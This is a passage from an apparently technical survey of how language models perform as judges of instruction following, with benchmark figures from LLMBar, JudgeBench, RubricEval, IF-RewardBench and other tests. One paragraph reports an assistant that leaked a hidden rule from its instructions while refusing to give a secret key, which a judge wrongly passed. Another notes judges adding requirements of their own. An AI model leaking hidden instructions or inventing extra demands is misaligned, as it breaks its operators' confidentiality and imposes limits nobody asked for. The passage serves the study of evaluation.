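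When the prompt stated the criterion instead of asking which answer was "better", GPT-4's accuracy on the neighbour pairs, where the misleading answer is about something else, rose from 64.2% to 78.7%. Part of its trouble with the plain prompt was therefore probably the word "better", which doesn't specify a criterion. On the answers that GPT-4 had written to be unhelpful, its accuracy rose by only about one point. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 32.0% to 30.6%, which suggests that it couldn't apply the criterion even when the prompt stated it.

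With Metrics, the judge first writes up to three questions about what a good answer to this instruction needs. For a request for three health tips, GPT-4's questions were whether the answer gives exactly three tips, whether they are useful, and whether it leaves out other advice. For the lift notice, the questions might cover the word limit, the hours and the apology. The judge then reads its questions alongside the two answers, but still gives a single verdict on the pair. Combining Metrics with Rules brought GPT-4 to 82.0%.

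With Reference, the judge writes its own short answer before comparing the other two. For the cube, that answer would presumably be 96, which makes the correct choice easy to recognise. Rules plus Reference reached 82.6%, and adding Metrics, which gives the combined prompt in the table, raised this to 82.8%.

A set of base-9 sums shows how much a judge can be helped by having its own answer. In base 9, 27 + 16 is 44, because 7 + 6 is one nine plus four. With Rules alone, GPT-4 picked the correct answer only 21.3% of the time, presumably because it favoured sums that would be right in base 10. When it explained its choice first, its accuracy was almost the same, at 22.2%. The combined prompt raised accuracy to 93.5%. Zeng and colleagues did not test Reference alone on these sums, but it is the most likely cause of the improvement, since a list of questions would not by itself correct the arithmetic.

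The method depends on the judge being able to do the task. On instructions that restrict the wording of the answer, which models often fail to follow themselves, GPT-4 reached only 55.6% with the combined prompt.

Swap is meant for judges whose verdicts depend on the order of the answers. The judge compares the pair in both orders and explains each verdict. If the verdicts conflict, it reads both explanations and makes a final decision. GPT-4's positional agreement, the share of pairs on which it gives the same verdict in both orders, rose to 96.0%, from 87.6% when it explained its verdicts without this last step. Its accuracy rose from 76.6% to 80.1%, still slightly below its 80.8% with Rules and no explanation. A judge can also be consistent but wrong. On the neighbour pairs, ChatGPT with Swap had 82.8% positional agreement but only 22.8% accuracy.

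Asking GPT-4 to reason before giving its verdict made it less accurate. Zeng and colleagues found that its explanations were often biased further towards the answer that looked better. Later models trained to reason at length behave differently.

GPT-4 performed about as well when it scored each answer separately from 0 to 9 instead of comparing the two, reaching 82.4% with the combined prompt. ChatGPT gave both answers the same score in roughly half of the pairs.

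The published averages give each of the four groups of adversarial pairs equal weight, whatever its size, and so obscure some differences between the groups. If every pair counts equally instead, GPT-4's accuracy rises from about 71% with the plain prompt to 84% with the combined one, a larger gain than the published averages show. On the 47 pairs with answers that GPT-4 wrote to be unhelpful, the combined prompt lowered its accuracy from 76.6% to 72.3%, but this is a difference of about two pairs and may be chance.

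Zeng and colleagues warn that GPT-4 might have an unfair advantage on those 47 pairs because it wrote the misleading answers. The scores show little sign of this. With the combined prompt, GPT-4 beat PaLM 2 by 8.5 points on these pairs and by 12 to 16 points on the other three groups. GPT-4 could also have been at a disadvantage if it rated its own writing too highly. The two effects may partly cancel out, and there are too few pairs to separate them.

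### Whether the gains hold for other models

Five models are too few to tell whether a prompt helps judges in general. *ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) combined 25 open models with 15 judging procedures and tested all 375 combinations on four datasets: the two parts of LLMBar, 200 pairs from MT-Bench, and 411 pairs from InstruSum, in which the instruction asks for a particular kind of summary of an article. The table gives the average accuracy of the 25 models for seven of the procedures.

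| Procedure | LLMBar adversarial | MT-Bench | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict directly | 53.5% | 70.7% | 66.2% |
| Analyse each answer alone, then compare | 61.8% | 69.7% | 67.9% |
| Use a reference answer by GPT-4o | 58.0% | 70.1% | 67.7% |
| Write metrics and a reference first | 58.3% | 70.0% | 67.6% |
| Explain, then give a verdict | 53.6% | 70.2% | 65.6% |
| Compare aspect by aspect in separate calls | 42.3% | 72.5% | 63.6% |
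| Stage a debate between several roles | 53.9% | 66.2% | 62.4% |

Seven procedures beat the direct verdict by a statistically significant margin, but the largest average gain was 1.7 points. The direct prompt contained guidance against bias, so the baseline probably included most of what Rules had added for GPT-4. Six procedures did significantly worse, including the debates and other elaborate methods that need several calls to the model. As before, Swap improved consistency far more than accuracy, which rose by only 0.6 points.

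The best procedure on average is PRePair, in which the judge analyses each answer on its own before comparing them. Nearly all of its advantage came from the adversarial pairs, where it gained 8.3 points, while it lost 1.0 on MT-Bench and 2.2 on InstruSum. Analysing an answer alone may make it easier to notice that it addresses a different question, because the judge is not yet comparing its style with another answer's.

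Comparing the answers aspect by aspect had the opposite effect. It was the best procedure on MT-Bench and on LLMBar's natural pairs, but its accuracy was well below chance on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. One possible reason is that a misleading answer can win on several aspects, such as clarity and detail, which together outweigh the one aspect that should decide the choice.

The prompts from three popular chatbot rankings, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, show a similar trade-off. With GPT-4o as the judge, they beat the direct prompt by 3 to 4 points on MT-Bench but scored only 70.2% to 78.8% on the adversarial pairs, compared with 84.5% for the direct prompt. Picking a prompt by its agreement with MT-Bench raters would therefore have meant choosing a worse judge of instruction following.

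Weaker models tended to gain more from a good procedure. With the procedure that suited it best, Llama 3.1 8B went from 50.9% to 69.4% on the adversarial pairs, while Llama 3.1 405B gained 4.7 points. These figures are somewhat too high as forecasts, because Liu, Shi and colleagues picked the best of 14 alternatives for each dataset after seeing the results, and some procedures would come out ahead by luck alone. One weak model, Llama 2 7B, gained only 0.2 points on the adversarial pairs.

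The most useful procedure also depended on the model. PRePair worked especially well for the ten weakest models, while having the model write metrics and a reference answer worked better for the ten strongest. This may be because a reference helps only when the judge can write a good one. A developer with a strong judge has little reason to adopt a method just because it raised the average across many weak ones.

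The models' rankings hardly changed with the procedure. Their ranking under the direct prompt had a rank correlation of 0.983 with their ranking by average accuracy across all 15 procedures. Testing several models with one sensible prompt is probably enough to find out which judges best.

The choice of dataset matters much more. Model rankings on three of the datasets correlated far more with one another than with rankings on the fourth, the adversarial pairs. For instance, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B differed by less than a point on both LLMBar's natural pairs and MT-Bench, but on the adversarial pairs Mixtral scored 58.9% and Llama 2 scored 32.4%.

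The Llama models suggest why the rankings diverge. With the direct prompt, they scored as follows:

| Model | LLMBar natural | LLMBar adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 65.0% | 36.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.0% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.5% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.0% | 83.1% |

Within the Llama 2 family, larger models did better on natural pairs and worse on adversarial ones, while the smallest was close to guessing on both. The larger models could apparently tell whether an answer was well written but not whether it did the task, so the adversarial pairs misled them more often. The stronger Llama 3.1 models could tell both. As judges become more capable, their scores on adversarial pairs can therefore fall before they rise, so a low score may come from a fairly capable model.

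### Scores since then

By 2024, some reward models scored far above the 31% to 38% range. In ReIFE, the reward model Nemotron-4-340B scored 84.6% on the adversarial pairs, about the same as GPT-4o. Training could also make a small model a good judge of these pairs. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B into the judge OffsetBias raised its score from 43.6% to 79.9%. But fine-tuning did not always help. Prometheus 2, which started from Mixtral, scored 37.3%, more than 20 points below Mixtral.

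In March 2026, Wen and colleagues described LLMBar as approaching saturation, the point at which scores are too high to tell good judges apart. On the adversarial pairs, Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.7%, DeepSeek-V3.2 88.1% and GPT-5 mini 85.3%, all below the experts' 95%. OpenAI's o1-mini had already reached 88.6% in ReIFE in 2024, so the top score had barely risen in more than a year. Some of the remaining errors may come from debatable labels, like the one on the sentence about the numbers 1 to 8, and better judges would not remove those errors.

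Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with only 8 billion parameters, also scored 88.1% on LLMBar, matching DeepSeek-V3.2 and almost matching Gemini 3 Flash. The three differed much more when Wen and colleagues had them rank several answers to each instruction by overall quality of instruction following. Their rank correlations with the gold rankings were 0.133 for Skywork, 0.288 for DeepSeek and 0.513 for Gemini.

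One reason may be that developers have had years to work on this kind of pair. RewardBench, a widely used test for reward models, includes LLMBar's pairs, so anyone who tuned a reward model for RewardBench was also tuning it for LLMBar. Another reason is that LLMBar's instructions are mostly short and limited to a single turn of conversation, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, while a real assistant may have to follow a rule that the user set five messages earlier.

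LLMBar can still identify weaker judges. Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.9% in the tests by Wen and colleagues. *VERA* (2026), a method for training small judges, averaged 65.0% on the adversarial pairs with an 8B model and 70.2% with a 14B model. The stronger of the earlier methods it was compared with reached 59.6% and 57.1% at those sizes. Size alone can't explain these low scores, because OffsetBias and Skywork did much better with 8 billion parameters. The training data probably matters a great deal. Although a high LLMBar score no longer proves much, it is still worth testing a small judge chosen to save money, because a low score is a clear warning.

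### When both answers address the question

A judge may recognize that two answers both attempt the task but fail to identify the correct one. *JudgeBench* tests this with 350 pairs on hard questions: 154 on academic knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Under its criteria, a judge should check instruction following first, then correctness, and use style to choose between answers that are equal on both. For example, if the question is what the capital of Spain is, "Barcelona" is a better answer than "1+1=2" because it attempts the question, even though it is wrong and "1+1=2" is true.

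To make the pairs, GPT-4o answered each question several times, and programs graded its answers against known solutions. Only questions with both right and wrong answers were kept. Each pair has one right and one wrong answer by the same model, so the two are similar in style and a judge can't gain much by preferring the more polished one. LLMBar does nearly the opposite, giving the wrong answer the better style.

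GPT-4o got 50.9% of the pairs right with a plain prompt and 56.6% with a prompt that had it solve the problem first. With the same prompt, the reasoning model o3-mini reached 80.9% at its highest setting. These models are now old, but the test is still hard for small judges. The two *VERA* judges scored 57.2% and 62.1%.

The JudgeBench paper describes GPT-4o's 50.9% as no better than guessing, which is too harsh. The test shows each pair in both orders and counts a verdict as wrong if it changes with the order. A judge that guessed at random each time would choose the right answer in both orders on only 25% of pairs, and one that always picked the first answer would score 0. The scoring also complicates comparisons with reward models, which scored between 59% and 64%, because order can't affect a reward model's verdict and guessing would therefore give it 50%.

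Judging these pairs was about as hard as solving the problems. GPT-4o was right 54.6% of the time when it answered the questions itself and 56.6% of the time as a judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6% as a solver and 64.3% as a judge. The two scores differed more within individual subjects, where models were generally better at judging mathematics than at solving it, and worse at judging code than at writing it.

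Models also had particular trouble with their own mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on pairs written by GPT-4o to 44.8% on pairs it wrote itself, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9% between the same two sets. Claude's pairs seem to have been somewhat harder for every judge, but that accounts for only a small part of Claude's drop. A model that writes a wrong answer because it misunderstands the problem is likely to make the same mistake when it judges that answer.

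## Checking each requirement and ranking several answers

Comparing a pair of answers only tests whether a judge can pick the better one. Training often requires more, because checklist methods use a verdict on every requirement and GRPO uses a score for each answer in a group. A judge can pick the right winner from a pair and still give bad verdicts on individual requirements and bad scores across a group.

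Of the four lift notices, one is correct, one apologises, one omits the hours, and one has both faults. A judge that overlooks every apology still prefers the correct notice to the one without the hours, so it would get full marks on a test that used only this pair. But it scores the four notices 1, 1, 2/3 and 2/3. GRPO converts these scores to advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the policy learns to write the apologetic notice as readily as the correct one.

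### How errors add up

If a judge is right about each requirement with probability $a$, and its errors are independent, then the probability that all $n$ of its verdicts on an answer are right is

$$P(\text{all right}) = a^n$$

At 90% accuracy and five requirements, this is $0.9^5 = 0.59$. About two answers in five get at least one wrong verdict.

| Accuracy per requirement | 3 requirements | 5 requirements | 10 requirements |
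|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

Real errors are rarely independent. A judge that misreads an answer may get several of its requirements wrong at once, so the same number of errors falls on fewer answers. With 90% accuracy and five requirements, the share of answers with no wrong verdict could be as low as 50%, if no answer has more than one wrong verdict, or as high as 90%, if every answer with a wrong verdict has all five wrong.

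A wrong verdict on one requirement doesn't always put two answers in the wrong order. Suppose one answer meets all five requirements and another meets four. If the judge is 90% accurate on each requirement and its errors are independent, the better answer gets the higher score 66% of the time, the two tie 26% of the time, and the worse answer wins 8% of the time. Most of the damage therefore comes from ties, which give the policy no information about which answer was better.

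This calculation generously assumes that the judge is equally accurate on requirements that an answer meets and on those it fails. In *IF-RewardBench*, the answers fail about a quarter of the requirements. If a judge with 90% accuracy made all of its errors on those failures, it would miss 39% of them.

### Requirements that judges dispute

In March 2026, Pan and colleagues tested judges with *RubricEval*. In each of its 3,486 cases, the judge reads an instruction, an answer and one requirement, and decides whether the answer meets that requirement. Nine open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters wrote the answers. The failures are mistakes the models made while trying to do the task, unlike most of the misleading answers in LLMBar.

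The test contains only cases on which GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and an experimental version of DeepSeek-V3.2 initially disagreed. These four models later agreed on the 2,034 easy cases, while o3 and DeepSeek-R1 settled the 1,452 hard ones. The easy set is about 10% of the 20,685 requirements the team started with, and the hard set is about 7%.

The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%. The judges gave reasons before their verdicts.

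| Judge (March 2026) | Easy set | Hard set | Part in making the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | not tested | 84.8% | Arbitrator |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0% | None |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not tested | 73.6% | Arbitrator |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3% | None |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% | None |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | not tested | 63.1% | One of the first four |
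| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7% | One of the first four |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears to do little better than chance, but the selection of hard cases biased the results against the first four models, whose verdicts on those cases could average no more than 75% accuracy at that stage. GPT-4o was not used in the selection, so its 56.0% is better evidence of a real weakness, though it may make some of the same errors as GPT-4.1, which has the same developer.

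The arbitrator, o3, had an advantage, but Gemini 3 Pro came within two points of it without one. The labels also limit a good judge's score. If the labels are right about 85% of the time, as arbitration was on the team's development cases, a perfect judge would score only about 85%, and the test can't distinguish between judges that are better than the top two.

### One requirement at a time or the whole checklist

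With eight answers and five requirements, a judge needs 40 calls if it checks each requirement separately, and eight if it checks all five in one call per answer. Pan and colleagues compared the two methods on a sample from both sets, with and without having the judge give reasons before its verdict.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, verdicts only | 63.4% | 61.0% |
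| Whole checklist, reasons first | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| One requirement, verdict only | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| One requirement, reasons first | 82.2% | 77.4% |

When GPT-4.1 gave reasons, judging one requirement at a time raised its score by almost 12 points, but this overstates the benefit. The labels for the easy cases came from agreement among four models, including GPT-4.1, that had also judged one requirement at a time and given reasons. On those cases, the last row therefore largely measures whether GPT-4.1 repeats its earlier judgments. It scored 95.7% on them, against 79.8% when it judged the whole checklist at once. On the hard cases, the gap was only 4 points.

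Qwen2.5-32B was not used for the labelling and still gained 7.5 points overall from separate calls. But even this comparison favours separate calls, because the test leaves out every requirement on which the four models agreed when they judged whole checklists. Judging the whole checklist at once probably works in those cases.

A fairer comparison uses human labels on cases that weren't chosen for disagreement. Peng, Qi and colleagues (June 2026) made one in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* They tested six judges on research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and on logs of coding agents, which averaged 49,400. On the reports, putting several requirements into one call changed accuracy little and sometimes improved it. On the coding logs, every judge lost accuracy once a call contained four or five requirements, often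 by more than ten points.

Judging a whole checklist in one call seems to reduce accuracy more when the evidence is harder to find. One call may well be enough for a 40-word notice, but separate calls are worth the extra compute for a long log in which the evidence for each requirement lies in a different place.

The judging method also affects how much judges' scores differ. Pan and colleagues had three judges score the same answers by Qwen2.5-7B. When the judges assessed whole checklists without giving reasons, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55% with GPT-5.1 and 80% with GPT-4o, with Qwen3-235B's score in between. That 25-point difference is larger than many of the improvements that papers report for new training methods. When the judges assessed one requirement per call and gave reasons first, the range narrowed to 62–74%.

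Closer agreement among judges doesn't prove they have become more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026), one method of clarifying the wording of criteria made judges agree more with each other but not more with people.

### Ranking a set of answers

*IF-RewardBench*, which Wen and colleagues released in March 2026, tests whether judges can rank several answers. It has 842 instructions and 6,011 answers. For each instruction, a single model wrote eight answers, which keeps differences in style small. The team then dropped any answer that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse than any of the others.

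The gold labels for each instruction form a preference graph, in which an arrow connects two answers if one is clearly better. Answer $y_v$ beats answer $y_u$ under Pareto dominance:

$$y_v \succ y_u \iff j_{vk} \ge j_{uk} \text{ for every } k, \text{ and } j_{vk} > j_{uk} \text{ for at least one } k$$

Here $j_{vk}$ is 1 if answer $v$ meets requirement $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. For the lift notices, this gives five arrows:

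| Notice | At most 40 words | Gives the hours | No apology | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 | 1 | All three others |
| Polished | 1 | 1 | 0 | The one with two faults |
| Without the hours | 1 | 0 | 1 | The one with two faults |
| With two faults | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |

No arrow connects the polished notice and the one without the hours, so the test never penalises a judge for preferring either one. The average graph in *IF-RewardBench* has about 7 answers and 11 arrows. Seven answers make 21 pairs, so the test scores about half of them.

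Judges ranked the answers in two ways. In the first, the judge received the checklist, judged all the requirements in a single call, and ranked the answers by the share of requirements met. In the second, it compared the answers in pairs without a checklist, and the team converted its choices into a ranking. The table gives Kendall's tau for both methods and the F1 score on failed requirements.

| Judge (March 2026) | F1 on failed requirements | Tau with checklist | Tau without checklist |
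|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.744 | 0.755 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.681 | 0.609 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.610 | 0.525 | not tested |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.335 | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.251 | 0.181 | 0.048 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | not applicable | not applicable | 0.133 |

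If we ignore ties, a judge with a tau of $\tau$ puts a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs in the right order. Gemini 3 Pro's 0.609 then corresponds to about 80% of pairs, and the human score of 0.755 to about 88%. Skywork, the best of the eight reward models, gets only 57%. The reward models had no checklist, so the fair comparison is with the last column, where the best general models still did far better.

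The checklist helped every general model in the table that the team tested with and without it, and it helped most where the instruction was spread over several messages. Without a checklist, DeepSeek-V3.2's tau fell from 0.397 on single messages to 0.208 on instructions with a system prompt, the standing rules a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. With the checklist, it did slightly better on system prompts than on single messages. Apparently, much of the difficulty is in working out what the answer had to do, and a checklist already lists those requirements.

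Nearly all of the judges did poorly when the system prompt and the user made conflicting demands. About a fifth of the instructions with system prompts come from a collection in which such conflicts are common, and the gold labels give priority to the system prompt. If the owner of the flats has set the rule "write every notice in English" and the manager asks for one in French, the English notice should rank higher. Without a checklist, most judges preferred answers that obeyed the user. GLM-4.6 had a tau of −0.568 on these cases, meaning it put more than three-quarters of the pairs in the wrong order. Only Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini scored above zero, at 0.161 and 0.211. Since nearly all the errors favor the user, telling the judge in its prompt that the system prompt has priority might remove many of them.

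### Missed failures and difficult requirements

In *IF-RewardBench*, the judges' main weakness was missing failures. On requirements that the answers met, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched people, with an F1 of 0.909 against their 0.923. On failed requirements it scored 0.681 against 0.744, and weaker judges were much further behind people. Qwen2.5-72B scored only 0.251 on failed requirements. Its 0.840 on met requirements was no better than the score of about 0.85 that a judge would get by always answering "met".

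Qwen2.5-72B also labelled the training pairs in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. That method averages scores and keeps only pairs with a wide gap in scores, which probably removed many of the pairs the judge would have got wrong.

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, May 2026) found a similar problem among newer judges. It labels each of 653 requirements "yes", "partial" or "no". One instruction asks for two grammatical sentences that avoid the letter "e". The answer consists of two grammatical sentences, but the second contains "a lone tree", so the labels are "yes" for the number of sentences, "no" for the letter and "yes" for the grammar.

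Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, 85.8%, but a judge that always answered "yes" would get 85.0%, because 555 of the 653 labels are "yes". The average of the F1 scores on the three labels is more informative, since always answering "yes" gets only 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on this measure, with 0.637, despite an accuracy of only 82.8%. Judges did worst on requirements labeled "partial", which they usually passed as fully met. Only 33 requirements have that label, so the exact scores on it are unreliable, but the judges' leniency is consistent with results from other tests.

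Judges in *IF-RewardBench* did best on requirements about numbers and formats. They did worst on style and situation, and were also furthest behind people on these two types. Wen and colleagues use "situation" for requirements that depend on social context, such as writing a notice that suits elderly residents. Requirements with several linked steps or an "if" were harder to judge than simple ones. Scores also fell when checklists were longer and when answers came from stronger models, whose failures are presumably less obvious.

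*RubricEval* partly contradicts this. Of the four judges that Pan and colleagues analysed by type, three were less accurate on format requirements than overall, though one by only 0.1 points. Three were also less accurate than overall on requirements to keep up a role, such as that of a shy child. The weaker results on format probably come from the choice of cases. Most formats are easy to check, so the first four models would have agreed on them and the test would have dropped them, leaving only the ones that are hard to check.

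Judges also differ in which types of requirement they check poorly. On requirements about the order of items, such as a list sorted by date, GPT-4o was right 61.3% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 94.7%. On consistency with earlier messages, o3-mini was right 74.2% of the time and Qwen3-235B 91.0%. A developer whose checklists contain mostly one type of requirement would learn more from a judge's score on that type than from its average.

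### Results for newer judges

Peng and colleagues tested the most capable judges in this group of tests. They had people label 2,458 cases, then tested 18 models on one requirement at a time. The scores are balanced accuracy from June 2026.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
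| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.9% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best judge matched people on the reports and came within about a point of them on the coding logs. The human scores may be a little high, because they appear to come from the annotators whose labels, after a review of disagreements, became the gold labels. A person who had no part in the labelling might score lower.

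The tests differ too much for these numbers to show rapid progress since March. The same model, gpt-oss-120b, scored between 75.9% and 89.6% across the two sets of *RubricEval* and the two kinds of material here. The team also removed about 6% of the original requirements because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify, and real checklists contain some of those. The scores do support the conclusion that, when the judge checks one clear requirement at a time, the best models of mid-2026 made about as many mistakes as careful people did.

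The remaining mistakes were mostly of two kinds. Sometimes a judge accepted partial evidence as full compliance. In one case, an assistant was required not to reveal its hidden instructions. When a user asked for a secret key, the assistant refused but revealed the hidden rule against sharing it. The judge passed the answer because the assistant had refused. In other cases, a judge added demands of its own, such as a particular wording that the requirement didn't mention.

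Strictness varied with the material as well as the model. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding logs, often treating optional steps as required, but tended to accept near matches on research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient on the logs but strict about facts and formats in the reports. Telling the judge to be strict raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on the coding logs by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so developers need to test such a prompt on their own judge.

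Repeating a judgment and taking the majority verdict helps with errors that vary from run to run. If a judge is right 60% of the time on a requirement, a majority of five is right 68% of the time. But if the judge is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers that to 32%. Peng and colleagues found that most of the gain came within three to five votes. In tests by Wen and colleagues, five votes raised GLM-4.6's tau from 0.422 to 0.484 but barely changed Qwen3-32B's.

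A vote among different models could help more, provided they make different mistakes. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between two models' errors was only 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the logs. That is encouraging, but the study did not test such a vote.

Some judges now give nearly the same verdicts every time they are run. *Rubricon* (2026), a paper on writing checklists automatically, reports that GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs. Repeated votes would improve such a stable judge little, because most of its remaining errors recur in every run.

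### Whether reasoning before a verdict helps

Zeng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 judged LLMBar's adversarial pairs less accurately when it explained its choice first (76.6% instead of 80.8%). Most later results show that reasoning first helps. In *RubricEval*, it raised accuracy on single requirements by 6.7 points for GPT-4.1 and 8.4 for Qwen2.5-32B. When Wen and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning mode, tau with the checklist fell from 0.422 to 0.284 for GLM-4.6 and from 0.285 to 0.253 for Qwen3-32B.

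The LLMBar pairs do not explain the difference. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models, with reasoning mode on and off, on RewardBench, whose "Chat Hard" category consists mostly of LLMBar pairs.

| Judge (September 2025) | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 44.5% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 46.6% | 60.1% |
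| Qwen3 4B | 60.1% | 78.8% |

Reasoning less than doubled the computation the 4B model used on these pairs, and it helped much more than a written rubric (68.9%) or a reference answer from a stronger model (70.3%). The smallest model stayed below 50% with or without reasoning, which suggests that reasoning cannot make up for too little ability.

The difference is probably the kind of reasoning. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation because the prompt asked for one, and such an explanation may only elaborate on the model's first judgment. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models to work through problems at length, which lets them check an answer against the instruction and change their first judgment. This difference would also explain why asking for an explanation slightly lowered the average accuracy of the 25 mostly older models in *ReIFE*.

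But GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-32B had no such training and still gained from giving reasons in *RubricEval*. There, the judge checks one answer against one requirement, so it can't argue for a more attractive answer, and its reasons have to point to something in the answer it is checking. Some of GPT-4.1's gain may come from the labels, because the models that set them also gave reasons first. *IF-RewardBench* doesn't have this problem, because people and programs set its labels.

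Reasoning helps judges more in some subjects than in others. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) compared small Qwen3 models with and without reasoning on three sets of pairs. The gains were largest in mathematics and coding, where a judge has to check steps. On questions about safety and general knowledge, reasoning helped little and sometimes hurt. In some of the failures, the judge brought in considerations irrelevant to the question while reasoning, much like the extra demands that judges added to requirements in the study by Peng and colleagues.

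It is unclear whether strong judges gain less from reasoning than weak ones. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a test of judges that read images as well as text, found that reasoning helped smaller models more. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), removing the explanation made weaker judges less consistent on hard comparisons, while a few strong ones stayed as consistent or improved. But in *IF-RewardBench*, turning off reasoning mode hurt GLM-4.6 far more than the smaller and weaker Qwen3-32B.

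Reasoning can also make verdicts less repeatable. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee and colleagues tested four models with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised each model's average F1 by between 0.02 and 0.05. But it also raised the share of requirements on which some models changed their verdict at least once in five runs, from 2.9% to 14.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 9.5% to 14.7% for GPT-5.2. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share fell slightly. A developer who turns on reasoning may therefore also need repeated votes, which adds to the cost.

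The least favourable evidence comes from *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, November 2026), which tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, a person chose the better answer or a tie on five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The newest judges were models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, at 68.8%, but always giving the most common label for each language and criterion would have scored 66.0%. The gap is small mainly because people declared many ties and the judges declared far fewer.

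When the judges handled all five criteria in one call, asking for reasons raised their average F1 by 1.4 points. Most of that gain came from three weak judges that had often failed to return a usable verdict, and six of the other nine got worse. With a separate call for each criterion, asking for reasons lowered the average by 1.5 points. When asked for reasons, all twelve judges did worse with separate calls than with a single call, the opposite of the result in *RubricEval*.

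These findings conflict less than they seem to. *PRIMEAPE* measures agreement with preferences, and a judge has little to verify when asked which answer sounds more natural. Only one person labelled each pair, so some of the apparent errors may be differences of taste. Relevance, defined as completing the user's request, comes closest to instruction following, but the judge still compares two whole answers without a list of requirements. The results are a good reason not to expect much from reasoning on matters of taste, but they provide little evidence on whether reasoning helps a judge check a specific requirement, such as whether a notice contains an apology.

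*PRIMEAPE* also shows that judges can give convincing reasons for wrong verdicts. Mikhailov and colleagues gave people the judges' reasons without the instruction or the answers, and asked which verdict each set of reasons supported. When the judge's verdict was wrong, readers inferred that wrong verdict 87% of the time and the correct one 2% of the time. A developer who reads the reasons without also reading the answers will therefore miss most of the errors.

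## Order, length and style effects on verdicts

An accuracy score measures how often a judge errs, but not which features of the input cause the errors. Researchers test for these by changing a feature that has no bearing on instruction following, such as which answer comes first, and checking whether the verdicts change. If the verdicts shift mostly in one direction, the judge has a bias.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measures that direction with a signed score:

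$$b = P(\text{prefers the answer with the feature}) - P(\text{prefers the answer without it})$$

The two answers should be equally good apart from the feature, so an unbiased judge calls a tie or picks each answer equally often, and scores 0. A judge that always picks the answer with the feature scores 1, and one that always picks the other answer scores −1.

A judge sometimes changes its verdict when it sees the same prompt again. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore send each original prompt twice to measure how often this happens. If an edit changes 15% of verdicts and a repeat changes 4%, the excess is 11 percentage points. The excess counts changes in both directions, so it shows that a feature affects verdicts but not in which direction.

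A judge that often picks the longer answer isn't necessarily biased toward length, because the longer answer may follow the instructions better. For example, if a notice must state the hours of a lift closure, "The lift is out of service on Tuesday. Please use the stairs." fails, and a good judge should pick a longer version that adds the hours.

Suppose the longer answer is correct in 70 of 100 pairs. A perfect judge picks the longer answer 70% of the time. So does a judge that never reads the instruction and picks the longer answer with probability 0.7. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), on judges that read images, uses a measure that separates the two:

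$$\text{length bias} = \text{Acc}_{\text{correct answer is longer}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{correct answer is shorter}}$$

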